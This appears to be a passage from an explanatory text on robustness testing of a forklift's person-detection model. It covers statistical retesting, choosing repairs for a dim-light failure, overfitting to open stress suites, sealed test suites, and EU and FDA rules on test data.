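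One correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each has only a 0.14% chance of a false failure. But this makes real failures easier to miss, which is a poor trade-off for a forklift. A better approach is to repeat each failed test on new clips, under a rule written in advance. For example, the rule could allow one repeat with twice as many clips and make that result final. Without such a rule, a team may keep repeating the test until the model passes. A model with a 30% chance of passing on each attempt has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

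Readers often can't tell from published results how large a role chance played. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, RoboArena compared robot policies in thousands of trials at seven institutions but reported neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

### Choosing a repair

Once the team has confirmed a failure, it has to find the cause, because each repair works for only some causes. A quick check is to ask several people to label the failed clips. If they can't find the person either, the camera didn't record enough information, and training can't supply it. If they can, the team can add clips from the failing condition to the training data and see whether the score rises.

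| Repair | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Collect real data | People can label the failed clips, and the training set has few like them | It is slow, and a new source can introduce a shortcut |
| Augment | The condition changes only the appearance, and the label stays right | Losses in other conditions |
| Simulate | The cases are rare or dangerous, or the timing of actions matters | The simulator may leave out the cause of the failure |
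| Change the sensors | People can't label the failed clips | The old training data no longer match |
| Narrow the permitted conditions | The condition is rare, and the product can detect it | Users ignore a limit that exists only in the manual |
| Withhold release | No repair passes, or nobody can explain the failure | Delay |

If the right answers themselves have changed, as in concept shift, the team needs newly labelled data, whichever other repairs it makes.

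Narrowing the permitted conditions is often the quickest fix, and a team can combine it with a slower one. The company could release the forklift for well-lit warehouses now and film in dim ones over the winter. A sensor that stops the forklift when the light falls below a set level would enforce the limit, though the company would have to test the sensor too.

### A lighting failure from diagnosis to retest

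After the model fails the test at 60 lux, for example, the company repeats the test on new clips and gets 78% again, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers can find the person in nearly all the missed clips, so the camera is recording enough detail. Separating the results by clothing shows that the model detects 94% of people in reflective vests and 62% of people without them. The training set contains few dark clips, and almost everyone in those clips wears a vest. The model has probably learned to rely on reflective strips in dim light.

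The company darkens copies of its daytime clips. It also films 600 dim clips in its training warehouses, with and without vests, and with as many empty lanes as occupied ones. It then trains three new versions and runs the whole suite on each, with these results among others:

| Added training data | 300 lux | 60 lux, vest | 60 lux, no vest | Smeared lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 94% | 62% | 93% |
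| Darkened copies | 97% | 95% | 78% | 89% |
| Real dim clips | 97% | 95% | 91% | 93% |
| Both | 97% | 96% | 95% | 92% |

Training on darkened copies alone is not enough for people without vests, and it lowers the smeared-lens score to just below its floor. The company would have missed this drop if it had repeated only the failed test. It chooses the version trained on both.

Because the company used these scores to choose a version, it retests that version with different aisles, lamps and people, at light levels from 40 to 80 lux. The model detects 93% of people without vests in 1,000 clips. The confidence interval is 91.2% to 94.4%, and its lower end would still be 90.4% if similarities between scenes halved the effective number of clips. The detection rate is four percentage points lower than in normal light, so the model passes both marks.

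At 20 lux, with a lamp broken, the same version detects only 55% of people. Reviewers can't find the person in most of the clips it misses either, so more footage of the same kind won't help. The company fits a light sensor that stops the forklift below 40 lux and starts testing a thermal camera, which will need its own training data.

### Overfitting the stress suite

After several rounds of repair, the score on a stress suite is no longer a fair estimate of how the model will do in new scenes. Suppose a suite has 100 dim scenes and the model fails in 20 of them. The team studies each failure and adds similar footage to the training set, and the score rises from 80% to 95%. If each addition helps only in scenes that closely resemble one in the suite, the success rate in other dim scenes may still be 82%. This is a form of leakage, because the test clips determined what the team added, even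 though the model never trained on them. The large gain on camera changes in LIBERO-Plus may be partly due to this kind of overfitting.

The company therefore needs a second suite, which it seals before repairs begin. This suite should use different sites, lamps and people, and include some changes that the open suite lacks, such as glare from a wet floor. Someone outside the development team keeps it and runs it only on versions that have passed the open suite. The developers learn which conditions failed but don't see the clips. The keeper can run the unrepaired model on both suites to check that they are equally hard. If that model scores 80% on each, and the repaired model scores 95% on the open suite but 82% on the sealed one, most of the improvement on the open suite was overfitting.

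The sealed suite also becomes less useful with repeated use. If a version that should fail has a 5% chance of passing, and the team submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. After a set number of attempts, the company should move the sealed clips into the open suite and record new ones. Chatbot developers can renew their tests with less work, because recent conversations supply new prompts for deployment simulation.

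### Legal requirements in the EU and the United States

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems but no numerical pass marks. Under the European Commission's *Article 10* text, as amended in July 2026, training and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as that purpose requires, and developers must identify any gaps that prevent compliance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's lifecycle, and resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Nolte and colleagues interpret this as covering distribution shift and want technical standards to explain how to measure it. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's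 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies these duties from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include areas of education and employment. They apply from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Machinery such as forklifts is now covered separately, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued non-binding guidance in December 2024 on planned changes to AI devices. Under this guidance, test data should represent the intended patients and environments, be independent of the training and tuning data, and generally come from different sites. Manufacturers should also define acceptance criteria before they change a model. Once the FDA has authorised a manufacturer's plan for changes, failure to meet the criteria can count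 as a deviation from the plan, and releasing the changed device anyway could be unlawful. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), still asks for a description of the planned changes, the method of validating them and an assessment of their impact. Separate draft guidance from January 2025 recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates, and generally separate results by patient group, site and equipment.
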